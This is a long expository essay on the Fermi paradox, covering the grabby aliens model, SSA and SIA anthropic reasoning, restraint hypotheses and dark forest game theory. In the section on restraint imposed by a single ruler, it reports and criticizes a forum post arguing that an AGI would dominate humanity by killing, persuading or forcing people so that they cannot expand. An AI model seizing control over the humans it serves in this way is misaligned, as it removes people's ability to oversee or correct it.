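Hanson and colleagues' result depends on hard steps, an idea that Mills and colleagues have criticized. Kipping thinks their criticism has reduced the model's impact. Without hard steps, there is much less reason to find the date of our appearance surprising, so the argument that grabby civilizations probably exist loses most of its force. But if they do exist, the fast-expanding ones would still be hard to see, because that conclusion follows from geometry.

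The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* raises a more awkward objection. It uses a much larger model, fails to reproduce the main finding, and attributes the failure to Hanson and colleagues comparing us with two different groups. To estimate the number of hard steps, they treat us as typical of civilizations on planets that, like Earth, stay habitable for about five billion years. To argue that we are early, they treat us as typical of all advanced life, including life on planets that last for trillions of years.

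Either comparison alone removes much of the puzzle. Among civilizations on planets like the Earth, several hard steps fit the evidence well, but we aren't especially early, because star formation is winding down and all such civilizations will appear within about 50 billion years. Among all advanced life, our date would be strange if there were both many hard steps and many long-lived habitable planets, which is a reason to doubt one of the two. In the Center on Long-Term Risk model, comparing us with all civilizations that have not expanded gives an 85 percent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. This result depends on assumptions about small stars, and it falls to 59 percent in a version where the upper limit on a planet's habitable life is at least 30 billion years.

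The model also assumes that territory looks different once expanders have taken it over. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* rejects this assumption and argues that, without it, the fitted numbers limit how densely expanders are spread through space, not how conspicuous they are. Hanson and colleagues partly agree. If the change is too subtle for us to have noticed, we can't infer the speed of expansion from the empty sky, and slow expanders are possible again. For that case, they suggest that astronomers look for long, faint circular arcs where altered space meets natural space.

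The model's other simplifications matter less here. It spreads civilizations evenly, although galaxies cluster. Real fronts might also stall or die out in places. Vidal and colleagues note that a front's speed depends on how long its builders stop to harvest energy and how fast their ships fly.

### Rules for reasoning about observers

These disputes stem from a disagreement about how to treat the fact that we exist. Suppose a ship carries either 10 passengers or 1,000, depending on a fair coin toss, and each passenger has a numbered cabin without windows. You wake up in one of the cabins. How likely is it that the ship carries 1,000 passengers?

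Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random draw from the observers who actually exist. Both ships have passengers, so waking up leaves the odds even. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), you weight each hypothesis in proportion to how many observers in your situation it contains. The full ship has 100 times as many, so the odds become 100 to 1 in its favour.

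Now you see that you are in cabin 7. A random passenger has a one-in-ten chance of being in that cabin on the emptier ship and a one-in-a-thousand chance on the full one. SSA therefore moves to 100 to 1 in favour of the emptier ship, while SIA moves back to even odds. (SSA's second answer is the pattern behind the doomsday argument, which infers from our early place in human history that there won't be very many more humans.)

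Each rule has a well-known weakness. SSA requires a reference class, the group from which you imagine yourself drawn, and different classes can give different answers. SIA leads to the case of the presumptuous philosopher, who is so sure that the universe contains as many observers as possible that he keeps believing it despite mounting experimental evidence against it. *Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* applies the same reasoning to the spread of life. If microbes can travel between stars, there might be a billion times as many civilizations as there would be otherwise, so under SIA they probably can. Our galaxy should then contain many planets with life, which makes the silence harder to explain.

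Two further rules avoid, in principle, choosing a hypothesis just by counting observers. Full Non-Indexical Conditioning, which Radford Neal proposed in 2006, uses only the probability that someone with exactly your memories exists somewhere. For observers with as many memories as humans have, it gives the same answers as SIA here. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, regard that as a defect and develop an alternative, Full Indexical Conditioning. It multiplies the chance that you exist by the chance that you are selected from everyone who exists. In the ship example, having a hundred times as many passengers makes your existence a hundred times as likely and your selection a hundredth as likely, so the two effects cancel.

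### How SIA lowers the expansion probability

To apply SIA to the expansion probability, let H be the rate at which civilizations reach humanity's stage, in the same units as A. A share q of them expand, so A = qH. The number of civilizations that find themselves where we are, in unoccupied space at the present date, is proportional to

H × exp(−H q v³ s)

The first factor counts how many arise, and the second is the share of space still free for them.

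Olson and Ord have very little idea what H is, so they give it a log-uniform distribution, with a probability density proportional to 1/H. Multiplying it by the number of observers cancels the H in front and leaves exp(−H q v³ s). Adding this up over all values of H gives

1 / (q v³ s)

SIA therefore replaces the prior P(q) with P(q)/q and the prior on speed, P(v), with P(v)/v³, each rescaled to add up to 1. This is because expanders compete with civilizations like ours for room. If q is half as large, civilizations at our stage can be twice as common before expanders crowd them out.

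Suppose we initially consider q, the fraction of civilizations that expand, equally likely to be anywhere from 0.01 to 1, with a mean of about 0.5. Dividing the probability density by q and renormalizing gives equal weight to equal ratios, so q is as likely to be between 0.01 and 0.1 as between 0.1 and 1. The mean falls to 0.99/ln(100), or about 0.21, and the chance that more than half of all civilizations expand falls from about 51 percent to 15 percent. The new mean depends heavily on the lower limit, and would be 0.11 if q could be as low as 0.0001.

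SIA favours a q of 0.01 over a q of 1 by a factor of 100. Finding no glowing galaxy among 100,000 favoured it by a factor of only 1.08 in the example with the widest range for λ. Someone who began with even odds would give a q of 1 a probability of about 1 percent after applying SIA, before considering any survey evidence.

The expansion probability combines the chance that a civilization survives to build highly capable agents with the chance that those agents expand. Olson and Ord show that if the two are independent, SIA divides the prior for each chance by the chance itself. This makes us more pessimistic about survival and more doubtful that advanced agents nearly always expand. Someone already certain that they always expand would attribute the whole change to survival.

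The effect on speed is stronger. Olson and Ord imagine someone who hears two equally convincing lectures, one implying a top speed of a tenth of light speed and the other nine tenths. SIA favours the lower speed by a factor of 729, which makes it more than 99.8 percent likely.

SIA still allows for expanders, because it favours a universe with many civilizations like ours, some of which probably expand. The Center on Long-Term Risk model puts the chance that we are alone in the observable universe below 0.1 percent, whether it starts from optimistic, moderate or pessimistic views about life. In the world that fits its evidence best, only 2.5 percent of civilizations expand, yet they already hold 22 percent of the observable universe. Kipping argues that if SIA is right, the sky should be crowded unless something removes potential observers, as expanders would. In his model, SIA gives the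 most weight to a universe that is about 63 percent full, the case A v³ s = 1 in the table above.

### What an empty sky would reverse

A search of the whole visible universe would change some of these estimates and leave others alone. Let f be the share of visible expanders that a search would detect. The chance that it finds none is exp(−f H q (1 − v³) s). Repeating the calculation with this extra factor gives each combination of q and v a weight of

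1 / (q × [v³ + f (1 − v³)])

If the search could have detected everything, f is 1 and the square bracket equals 1, so the estimate of speed returns to what it was before applying SIA. SIA had made low speeds look likely because they leave room for many civilizations, but many of those slow expanders should also have been visible. In the example of the two lectures, a search that finds nothing lowers the probability of the slow speed only to 98.5 percent if f is 1 percent, to 88 percent if f is 10 percent, and back to 50 percent if the search is perfect.

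Even a very good search would not change the factor of 1/q. The number of visible expanders depends on H and q only through their product, and H could be almost anything, so a search can't distinguish a universe with many civilizations that rarely expand from one with few that usually do. By Olson and Ord's reasoning, the estimate of q recovers only if humanity starts to expand. Seeing one civilization succeed in expanding would multiply the weight of each value of q by q, which cancels the earlier division.

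Even if a complete search found no expanders, the universe might not stay empty. Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, applies SIA to the rate at which expanders appear and finds that the chance of at least one being visible is 1 − v³, where v is their speed as a fraction of the speed of light. That chance is better than even for any speed below about 0.8. After such a search, his formulas imply that expanders would now occupy an expected 11 percent of space if they travel at half the speed of light and 42 percent if they travel at nine tenths. In the far future, they would fill more than 95 percent of space at either speed.

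Astronomers are a long way from such a search. Olson and Ord leave open the value of f for existing data. It is probably small for fast expanders, because existing heat surveys cover mostly nearby galaxies.

### How other rules change the answer

Under SSA, the result depends heavily on the reference class. Suppose the class contains every civilization that ever reaches our stage. Doubling H then doubles both the number of civilizations in our situation and the size of the class, so H matters only through how quickly expanders fill space, which again depends on the product of H and q. Because H is uncertain over a very wide range, the estimate of q stays close to its prior value, leaving only the weak evidence from the galaxy surveys. Full Indexical Conditioning gives the same result for the same class.

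If the class also includes the inhabitants of expanding civilizations, the estimate of q falls after all. As long as expanders are too rare to get in one another's way, the space they eventually hold grows in proportion to H × q × v³. If they fill it with observers, nearly everyone lives in an expanding civilization, and a low q makes our own position less unusual. The result is division by q and v³, much as under SIA, but for a different reason. Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of class doesn't alter substantive conclusions, provided the class is large enough for the question. That condition matters here because the two classes give different answers about q.

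Another approach is to deny that there is a single right answer. *Anthropics and Fermi* proposes scoring every observer's probability estimates and asking which policy does best. Averaging the scores over all observers who exist leads to estimates like those of SSA, while adding them up gives estimates like those of SIA. The choice between the rules then depends on what one wants the estimates to achieve.

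The Center on Long-Term Risk model extends this to decisions about how to act. Someone who wants to do the most total good has the most influence in worlds where their own civilization expands. Giving those worlds more weight multiplies a world's weight by q, the share of civilizations that expand, which cancels the division by q under SIA. In the model's example of a world worth betting on, about 90 percent of civilizations expand. This is a recommendation about where to direct effort, not evidence that q is high.

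Olson considers SIA the weakest part of his argument. Its predictions hardly depend on the details of cosmology or on our initial uncertainty, and he takes this as a sign of how much the assumption is adding. But he and Ord think that engineering could test it. Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send tiny spacecraft to nearby stars, aims for a fifth of light speed. Unless a wide search of the sky finds nothing first, SIA predicts that the project's engineers will run into unexpected difficulties and that the practical speed limit will be surprisingly low. If much higher speeds prove practical, either SIA or the cosmology is wrong, and the case for a lower q fails too.

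## Models of slow growth, restraint and low-energy expansion

If many civilizations have reached humanity's stage, something has kept nearly all of them from filling their galaxies with visible engineering. Many may have died out. Under several other hypotheses, they survive but grow too slowly to have reached us, prefer to stay at home, or spread widely while using very little energy.

### Why one exception is enough

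All of these hypotheses face an objection that Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014) named the monocultural fallacy in the first G-HAT paper. The fallacy is to take an explanation that might hold for one culture and apply it to every culture of every species, throughout the history of the galaxy. The objection generalizes Hart's reply that a contemplative civilization might lose interest in contemplation.

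If n civilizations decide independently whether to expand, and each abstains with probability r, the chance that all abstain is rⁿ. This exceeds 0.5 only if r is above 0.5^(1/n).

| Civilizations in the galaxy | Abstention needed for silence to be likelier than not | Chance of silence if each abstains with 99% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 99% |
| 10 | 93.3% | 90% |
| 100 | 99.3% | 37% |
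| 1,000 | 99.93% | 0.004% |
| 100,000 | 99.9993% | Almost 0 |

A long-lived civilization also has many chances to start expanding. If it lasts a million years, an overall abstention rate of 99.93 percent requires its chance of starting to expand in any given year to average less than one in 1.4 billion. Wright and colleagues add that a species living around several stars would not remain a single culture, because messages between the stars take years. Each settlement would have to abstain separately.

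The calculation assumes that whether one civilization expands is independent of whether others do. A law of physics that made expansion impossible would stop all of them. If there is a 10 percent chance that such a universal barrier exists, the chance of silence is at least 10 percent, however many civilizations there are. A good explanation of silence in a crowded galaxy therefore needs a cause that all civilizations share. If there have been only a few civilizations, a weaker cause could be enough, but Wright and colleagues point out that assuming so few amounts to accepting Hart's conclusion that intelligent life is rare.

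### Settlement by slow diffusion

Newman and Sagan (1978; published as a journal article in 1981), in *Galactic Civilizations*, argued that Hart had confused the speed of a ship with the speed at which settlement spreads. A new settlement needs time to build up its population and industry before it can send out ships of its own. On Earth this has taken centuries or millennia. They suggested one could call American exploration of the solar system a fifth-order Phoenician venture, since Phoenicians settled Carthage, Carthaginians settled ports in Iberia, and Iberians reached America.

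Their model treats settlement as diffusion, the mathematics that biologists use for the spread of animals such as muskrats. Diffusion is slow because the individual moves are random. A drunk who staggers from lamppost to lamppost, equally likely to go left or right each time, will typically be only about ten lampposts from the bar after a hundred moves. The population P of each settled world follows the logistic law

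dP/dt = γP (1 − P/P_max)

where γ is the growth rate when there is plenty of room and P_max is the largest population the world can support. Emigration depends on how crowded a world is, and only worlds at the frontier contribute to further expansion.

Under these assumptions, settlers from the nearest other civilization would have reached the Earth only if that civilization had lasted more than 30 million years. If its population did not grow at all, it would have had to last 13 billion years, nearly the age of the universe. Newman and Sagan thought that growth close to zero was the realistic case. At 2 percent a year, a population multiplies 22,000-fold in 500 years, and even ships travelling at the speed of light could not reach new living space fast enough to hold it. Newman and Sagan also suggested that people who no longer aged would have to limit births more strictly, and might consider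 space travel too dangerous.

Wright and colleagues object that the model treats the stars as fixed, whereas their motion would spread the settlements, as it does in later simulations by Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues. They estimate that settlers would fill the galaxy within a billion years, even if ships travelled at 30 kilometres per second and each settlement launched only one every 10,000 years.

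They also doubt that crowding would drive emigration, since no fleet could carry away enough people to relieve a planet. Europeans settled the Americas in small numbers, for social and political reasons, once they had suitable ships. A civilization with a stable population could settle other planets the same way. Zero population growth may well be universal in the long run, but it wouldn't prevent settlement, so it could explain the silence only if every long-lived civilization also launched ships extremely rarely.

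### Growth that cannot last

Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, argue that exponential growth may be unsustainable for any intelligent civilization. Fast-growing civilizations would use up their resources and collapse, leaving only those that grow too slowly to have filled the galaxy. Their evidence comes from human societies. Resource depletion probably contributed to a large fall in Easter Island's population, while the !Kung San of the Kalahari Desert have lived without exponential growth. World population growth is also slowing.

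A civilization might instead grow quickly, fill its galaxy and then level off. Haqq-Misra and Baum accept that this is possible in principle, but since nobody has observed a galactic civilization, they conclude that it hasn't happened. This argument is circular because the absence of galactic civilizations is what they set out to explain.

Filling a galaxy doesn't require exponential growth, which can't continue for long. If a frontier moves through a flat galaxy at a constant speed, the territory behind it grows in proportion to the square of the time t, so its fractional growth rate is 2/t. After a million years, that is 0.0002 percent a year. At a hundredth of the speed of light, the frontier would by then be 10,000 light-years from where it started.

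A collapse in one place also would not necessarily stop settlement elsewhere. Wright and colleagues compare settlers in space with the early humans who left Africa. A tribe could exhaust its land and fail, but the tribes were too widely scattered for one failure to cause the others, and their number kept rising while there was new land to occupy. The sustainability argument therefore works only if it applies to nearly every settlement of every civilization. Even then, Haqq-Misra and Baum allow that slow-growing civilizations could explore with small, long-lived probes, and they recommend searching the solar system for such probes.

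### Burnout or deliberate levelling off

*Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening* (Wong and Bartlett, 2022) offers a more specific mechanism, based on data about cities. Luís Bettencourt and colleagues found in 2007 that quantities such as wages, patents and crime rise faster than a city's population. Each is roughly proportional to N^β, where N is the population and β is about 1.2, so a city with twice as many people has about 2.3 times as much of each. The usual explanation is that people in larger cities have more contact with one another. Total energy use also rises faster than population, although road surface and the length of electrical cables rise more slowly.

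Bettencourt and colleagues turned this into an equation for growth:

dN/dt = (Y₀/E) N^β − (R/E) N

The first term is the growth that the city's resources allow, and the second represents the resources used to maintain its people. R is the amount needed to maintain one person, E is the amount needed to add one, and Y₀ sets the scale of the resources. If β is above 1 and growth continues unchecked, the population becomes infinite in a finite time. A real city would run out of resources first, unless an innovation changed the terms of the equation. Innovation only postpones the crisis, and the time until the next one is proportional to 1/N^(β−1), so larger populations have to innovate more often.

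Wong and Bartlett suggest that the internet is turning the world into one global city, which would follow the same equation. Eventually crises would come faster than innovations, and civilization would collapse. They call this asymptotic burnout. A civilization that saw the danger in time might choose stability over growth, which they call a homeostatic awakening. As small examples, they cite the recovery of the ozone layer, the 1982 agreement to stop commercial whaling, and the cut in nuclear warheads from more than 70,000 to fewer than 14,000. Either outcome would end expansion. They describe the barrier as inevitable, but say there is no evidence yet that the idea is true.

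With a β of 1.2, crises become more frequent only slowly as the population grows. If nothing else changes, a tenfold increase in population shortens the time between crises by 37 percent, and it would take a 100,000-fold increase for crises to come ten times as often. Wong and Bartlett suggest that β could be larger once machines communicate mainly with other machines, though they call this effect speculative. If β were above 2, the intervals between crises would shrink so quickly that they added up to a finite time, which would put a firm limit on the civilization's life.

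Jackson and Criado-Perez (2024), in *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, question the inference from cities to civilizations. The pattern varies even among cities. Crime in India, for example, rises more slowly than population, with an average exponent of 0.87. Wong and Bartlett mention the fall of Angkor, Babylon and Chichén Itzá, but successor states took over much of what those societies had built, and humanity as a whole has never collapsed. National governments can also learn from one another's mistakes. Jackson and Criado-Perez's argument requires only that a few civilizations would escape burnout.

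The mechanism also depends on constant contact, which would be impossible between settlements that wait years for each other's messages. Burnout would therefore have to happen before a civilization established a self-sufficient settlement elsewhere.

### Technology that stops improving

A limit set by physics would be the same everywhere, so it would avoid the monocultural fallacy. Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe*, proposes that technology levels off somewhat above our own, well short of what a Dyson sphere would require. The galaxy would then contain a modest number of civilizations, perhaps 100,000, none of them capable of large-scale astroengineering or interested in it. Corbet points to slower progress in computer chips, the fall in US energy use per person since 1979, and research suggesting that papers and patents have become less disruptive.

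These trends cover only a few decades on one planet, and using less energy per person is not a sign that a country has reached a technological limit. Corbet replies that even if the slowdown is temporary, technology must eventually reach a limit. That is probably true, but the explanation works only if the limit is low.

Corbet doesn't set the limit on technology low enough to prevent expansion. The model includes self-replicating probes that advance at a thousandth of the speed of light, fast enough to cross the galaxy in about 100 million years. Machines that can copy themselves from local material could probably also build large numbers of solar collectors. So the civilizations in this model hold back mainly because they lack a motive.

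Corbet suggests that a civilization would become bored after meeting about 100 others at the same level, and would decide that another meeting was not worth the time or the risk that its probes would turn dangerous. With 100,000 civilizations in the galaxy, it would reach this point after 1.8 million years, when its probes had travelled about 1,800 light-years and explored roughly 0.1 percent of the galaxy.

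Corbet calls the assumption that civilizations lose interest in exploring possibly the weakest link in the argument, because it requires either enough civilizations to make exploration dull or a universal lack of interest in self-replicating probes. Boredom with other civilizations could not have stopped the first one in the galaxy, which had no others to find. If 100,000 civilizations decided independently, each would need a probability of stopping above 99.9993 percent to make it more likely than not that all of them stopped.

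### Civilizations that prefer to stay compact

In *Against the Empire* (2008), the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that advanced civilizations would have little reason to expand. He contrasts an "empire-state", which keeps spreading among the stars, with a "city-state", which stays near home and tries to use its resources as efficiently as possible. Biological evolution gave living things the drive to have many offspring and occupy every available habitat, but Ćirković expects that drive to disappear once a civilization consists of machines or uploaded minds.

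A compact civilization also computes more efficiently than a spread-out one, because signals take less time to cross it. A mind spread over several light-years would wait years for an answer from its far side. Ćirković adds that a compact civilization could live on local energy for a very long time, for example by drawing on the gravity of a dead star.

As historical support, *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, by Ćirković and Robert Bradbury, points out that human history contains countless city-states but no more than two dozen imperial powers. That comparison may support the opposite conclusion, because a few empires took over many of the city-states, much as a few expanding civilizations could take over a galaxy.

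Ćirković's argument is a good reply to anyone who expects aliens to expand because life on Earth does. In a later review, *Fermi's Paradox* (2009), he writes that interstellar expansion "should not be a default hypothesis". But the convergence thesis doesn't rely on biological drives, since it also covers goals that evolution never produced. Signal delays are a reason to keep a single mind compact, but many useful projects don't need quick answers. An agent could build separate computers around other stars, or bring the material home, as Ćirković suggests.

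Natural selection may also continue among machines. If some copy themselves more than others and pass on that tendency, the ones that spread will come to outnumber the rest. Avoiding this would require machines that rarely copied themselves, or firm control over those that did.

The city-state model is only a partial exception to the claim that advanced agents expand. Ćirković defines an advanced civilization as one that uses all the energy of its home system, so a search of individual stars might find it. He also expects it to send small probes through the galaxy to gather information, as Greek city-states kept scouts abroad. A survey of other galaxies would not detect such a civilization, but its probes would need only different instructions to begin building.

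### Diminishing returns and cheap probes

In *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, Vallstrom (2026) argues that beyond some point extra resources are hardly worth having. Vallstrom defines the benefit f(x) from an amount x of resources as having diminishing returns if it eventually grows more slowly than every root of x (the square root, the cube root and so on), as a logarithm does. Studies have found that people's life satisfaction rises roughly with the logarithm of their income, and that rich countries gain little well-being from using more resources.

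Vallstrom adds that evolution favours cooperation, in machines as well as in living things, and that cooperation becomes easier as agents lose less by giving something up. Old societies and their AIs would therefore need a good reason to do anything as disruptive as taking over a galaxy, and would find none. This gives them a shared reason not to expand, which any answer to the monocultural fallacy must provide. The reason has to hold in nearly every case because, by Vallstrom's calculation, a single society could settle the whole galaxy in about 500,000 years at a tenth of the speed of light.

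However, an agent with logarithmic returns still has a reason to expand, because every tenfold increase in power is worth the same amount. Going from humanity's present power use to the Sun's full output takes about 13 tenfold increases, and going from the Sun to the whole galaxy takes about another 11. The second step is therefore worth about four fifths as much as the first.

Starting to expand takes very little energy by comparison. A 10-kilogram probe moving at a hundredth of the speed of light has 4.5 × 10¹³ joules of kinetic energy, which the Sun emits in about a tenth of a trillionth of a second. As Bostrom argued, even a very small benefit can justify a self-replicating probe. An agent would decline to launch one only if its benefits levelled off completely, if it disliked some consequence of expanding, or if it thought the probe was dangerous.

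Some benefits of expansion level off, and Vallstrom gives backups as an example. If each of n independent copies has a probability p of achieving a goal, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 90 percent, three copies raise that chance to 99.9 percent. An agent that wanted only to be safe might send out a modest number of copies and stop.

The evidence about human satisfaction may also not apply to machines. An agent that wanted to perform as many calculations as possible would value the second star as much as the first. And an agent could cooperate with all its neighbours and still use the light of uninhabited stars.

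### Expansion that uses little energy

Sergey Popov proposed in 2026 that if civilizations wanted to expand across the galaxy mainly for prestige and romance, they would give up on it once they let AI make their most important decisions. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Sergey Ivliev agrees that a rational AI would have no use for an empire but thinks it would still want backups. Once machines can run, repair and extend industry beyond their home planet without constant supervision, sending small probes with knowledge, genetic information and tools to other stars takes few resources.

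Ivliev expresses the case as

pV > c

where p is the chance per billion years of a catastrophe that would destroy a civilization with no backups elsewhere. V is the value it places on its survival and knowledge, and c is the share of its energy budget that the backups would cost. There are roughly 10,000 target systems within 100 light-years, so launching one 10-kilogram probe a year would cover them in 10,000 years. For a civilization that uses 10¹⁶ watts, the energy of the launches would be about one part in seven billion of its budget. If it values its survival as much as everything else that its energy buys, V is 1, and launching is worthwhile even if p is only one in a few billion.

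The formula leaves out the cost of developing the probes, the chance that they fail, and the danger they might pose. A civilization could easily put that danger at more than one in a billion. In response, Ivliev proposes limiting how often the probes can copy themselves, checking them regularly and giving the civilization a way to shut them down.

These probes would spend long periods switched off, avoid living worlds and use only small amounts of local material. Ivliev estimates that their outposts could number between a million and a billion after a few million years. The infrared surveys of galaxies would miss them, as they would miss even a civilization like ours around every star. Ivliev therefore accepts the part of the expansion claim that says advanced agents spread, but rejects the part that says they capture stellar energy.

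Ivliev argues that a universal refusal to expand is implausible, because civilizations will have different values and only one has to expand. The same argument applies to quiet expansion. If many civilizations had outposts around other stars, one of them would probably want to use the starlight, and it would already have machines there to start building collectors.

Ivliev avoids this difficulty by attributing the silence near us mainly to the rarity of civilizations with such industry. Since nobody has found even a small probe here, Ivliev concludes that they have probably never arisen within reach of the solar system. But searches for small artefacts have been very limited, so the absence of probes is weaker evidence than the absence of glowing galaxies.

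### Restraint imposed by a single ruler

Voluntary restraint is fragile because cultures differ and change. A singleton could enforce restraint within its own domain by preventing all its descendants and subjects from expanding. Newman and Sagan had already considered a similar idea, a "Codex Galactica" that an old civilization might impose on younger ones. Their version protected inhabited planets, though, so it would not have kept anyone away from empty star systems.

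*The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this kind of control probably explains the silence. The post assumes that either humanity is first or something universal stops civilizations like ours from becoming visible on a cosmic scale. It reasons that large-scale space industry would require enormous computing power, and that anyone with that much would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. It concludes that the AGI must stop humans from expanding, since they would be unlikely to restrain themselves for long.

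The AGI could do this by killing them, by persuading them or by force. The post argues that force is the most likely, because persuasion would have to work on everyone forever, and an AGI that killed its makers would also have to choose to stay small. It concludes that the silence is evidence against a good long-term future in which no AGI dominates.

One reader replied that we don't see large AI civilizations either, so whether AIs dominate living beings is a separate question. Someone defending the post in the same discussion argued that without domination, the silence needs two explanations, one for why living beings don't expand and another for why their AIs don't. A single ruler with stable preferences could enforce the same policy on both.

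The defence shows that a singleton could make a civilization's behaviour uniform, but not that it would choose restraint. If each singleton had an even chance of preferring to stay small, the chance that ten independent ones all did so would be about 0.1 percent. Bostrom's argument for expansion is also clearest for a singleton, because a singleton has no rivals to complicate its plans. The post's argument therefore works only if nearly every singleton rejects the policy that the expansion claim predicts for it.

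A singleton that stays at home also has no power over civilizations elsewhere. A thousand civilizations would produce a thousand singletons, each of which would have to choose restraint with a probability of at least 99.93 percent. The number of independent decisions falls to one only if the first singleton spreads through the galaxy and polices it, in which case it has expanded, even if it leaves the stars alone. Wright and colleagues make a similar point about hypothetical machines that roam the galaxy destroying life, which would be a galaxy-spanning civilization too.

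Slow communication between stars would be less of a problem for a software singleton than for a human government. It could send out copies of itself that shared its goals and needed no further orders, though those goals would have to stay the same for millions of years.

The post's biggest weakness is its starting assumption that the possibility of humanity being first is too narrow to be the default. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's study of the Drake equation gave a 52 percent chance that we are alone in the galaxy, before taking the silence into account. If that is even roughly right, the silence can be explained without any enforcement.

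### Which hypotheses would refute the expansion claim

A counterexample would be an agent that had the ability and time to capture the energy of many stars but chose not to, rather than a civilization that collapsed first.

| Hypothesis | What it must cover | What it would mean for the expansion claim |
|---|---|---|
| Slow diffusion | Nearly every spacefaring civilization | A counterexample only if the settlers could have gone faster |
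| Collapse or burnout | Nearly every civilization, before it has independent settlements | Leaves the claim untested |
| Deliberate levelling off | Nearly every civilization that avoids collapse | A real counterexample, if the civilization could still have expanded |
| A low technological limit | Every civilization, through shared physics | Makes expansion impossible but says nothing about motives |
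| Compact city-states | Nearly every advanced civilization | A real counterexample to unlimited spreading, but not to using the home star |
| Diminishing returns | Nearly every old society and its AIs | A real counterexample |
| Quiet expansion | Nearly every civilization that expands | Refutes energy capture and supports spreading |
| Enforced restraint | Nearly every singleton, or the first in each galaxy | The ruler is a counterexample if it stays at home, but its subjects are not |

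The expansion claim is about almost any advanced agent, so finding one civilization that had chosen to stay at home would not necessarily disprove it. The claim would be false if the galaxy were crowded and chosen restraint explained its silence. If 1,000 independent civilizations were able to expand, silence would be more likely than not only if each had less than about a 1 in 1,400 chance of expanding.

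## Game theory of hiding and pre-emptive attack

Fear of attack is another possible reason not to build anything visible. Bostrom's argument for unlimited expansion concerns a singleton with no serious rivals, and he warns that agents unsure whether other superintelligences exist may be important exceptions. By his reasoning, such agents would want to protect themselves and, where possible, eliminate threats. Surrounding a star with collectors would reveal their location to rivals that might attack them.

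On this view, hiding follows from the same drives as expansion. A silent sky would then not be evidence against the convergence thesis, only against the claim that agents act on those drives visibly. Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, gives two arguments, one from the need to hide and one from an imperative to colonize, that any advanced civilization we met would probably be an artificial intelligence and a threat to our existence.

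### From hostile probes to the dark forest

The astronomer David Brin described an early version of the pre-emptive attack scenario in "The Great Silence", his 1983 survey of explanations for the missing aliens. In it, someone long ago released self-replicating probes that spread through the galaxy and destroy new civilizations soon after they discover radio, and Brin pointed out that a single release would be enough.

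In Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008), civilizations stay silent out of fear, like armed hunters in a forest at night. The argument starts from the axioms that survival is a civilization's first need and that civilizations keep growing while the amount of matter stays the same. Liu adds a "chain of suspicion", in which neither side can verify what the other intends or what the other believes about it. He also adds a "technological explosion", in which a weak neighbour can become deadly in less time than it takes to exchange messages. A civilization that finds another is therefore safest if it destroys the other at once.

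*Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) describes the extreme case of a civilization travelling close to the speed of light. Little time passes for such a civilization, so it would see rivals emerge very suddenly and would have a strong motive to hide or strike first.

Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, explain why communication might not help civilizations avoid conflict. People can learn an unknown language by watching how its speakers use it, but radio signals between stars come without any shared context. They conclude that contact could lead to a Hobbesian trap, in which each side attacks because it fears that the other will. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) quotes a more cautious rule that Chao Yu proposed in 2015, which is to reduce contact with the outside and leave other civilizations alone, because a more advanced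 one might see an attack.

### When hiding pays

In *Dark Forest Theory* (2026), Changkun Ou models the novel's argument as a formal game and finds that its two axioms alone do not make conflict inevitable. Civilizations that put survival first could still live in peace if they could verify each other's intentions, if someone punished attackers, if strikes usually failed, or if they were close enough to interact often.

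Each civilization first chooses whether to be visible. Let M be the loss from extinction, B the benefit of being visible and C the cost of hiding. The risk of extinction is ρ_D for a civilization that others have found and ρ_0 for one that they have not. The payoffs are:

| Choice | Others find it | Nobody finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Be visible | B − ρ_D M | B − ρ_0 M |
| Hide | −C − ρ_D M | −C − ρ_0 M |

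Being visible is better in both columns, so hiding helps only by making discovery less likely. If others find a visible civilization with probability d_V and a hidden one with probability d_H, hiding is better when

(d_V − d_H)(ρ_D − ρ_0) M > B + C

For example, suppose others find half of all visible civilizations but only 1 percent of hidden ones, and discovery adds 10 percentage points to the risk of extinction. Hiding then lowers that risk by 4.9 percentage points, so the left side is 4.9 percent of M. A civilization should hide unless the benefits of visibility, plus the resources it saves by not hiding, are worth the added risk.

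When the condition holds for every civilization, universal hiding is an equilibrium, meaning that none could do better by becoming visible. This requires only that some civilizations are hostile and that M is large enough. Ou assumes, as the novel does, that survival outweighs everything else, but accepts that the conclusion weakens if a civilization would trade some safety for other goals.

Many of the agents in the expansion claim would make that trade. B is the value of contact for a civilization deciding whether to send radio messages, but for one deciding whether to surround its star, B is the value of about 20 trillion times the power humanity uses. An agent that wanted to perform as many calculations as possible should accept a 4.9 percent risk for that much power, while one that needed little energy but a very long future should hide.

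### When striking first pays

Once two civilizations have found each other, each can strike or wait. Let S be the chance that a strike destroys its target, and K the cost of striking. Ou assumes that a failed strike reveals the attacker, whose target then strikes back with the same chance of success. One side's payoffs are:

| Choice | The other side waits | The other side strikes |
|---|---|---|
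| Wait | 0 | −S M |
| Strike | −(1 − S) S M − K | −(1 − S) S M − K |

If p is the chance that the other side will strike, striking first is better when

p > 1 − S + K/(S M)

If strikes take few resources and work 90 percent of the time, a civilization should strike when it sees more than a 10 percent chance that the other side will. If they work only 20 percent of the time, the threshold rises to 80 percent.

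Mutual restraint and mutual attack can both be equilibria. For a civilization that has no idea which to expect, striking is the safer choice if a strike takes few resources and its chance of working, S, is above (1 − h)/2, where h is the share of civilizations that always attack. If h is 10 percent, S must be above 45 percent.

The bottom row of the table has the same payoff in both columns, so in the model an attacker always hits before the other side fires. That is doubtful between stars, where the other side's weapon may already have been travelling for centuries.

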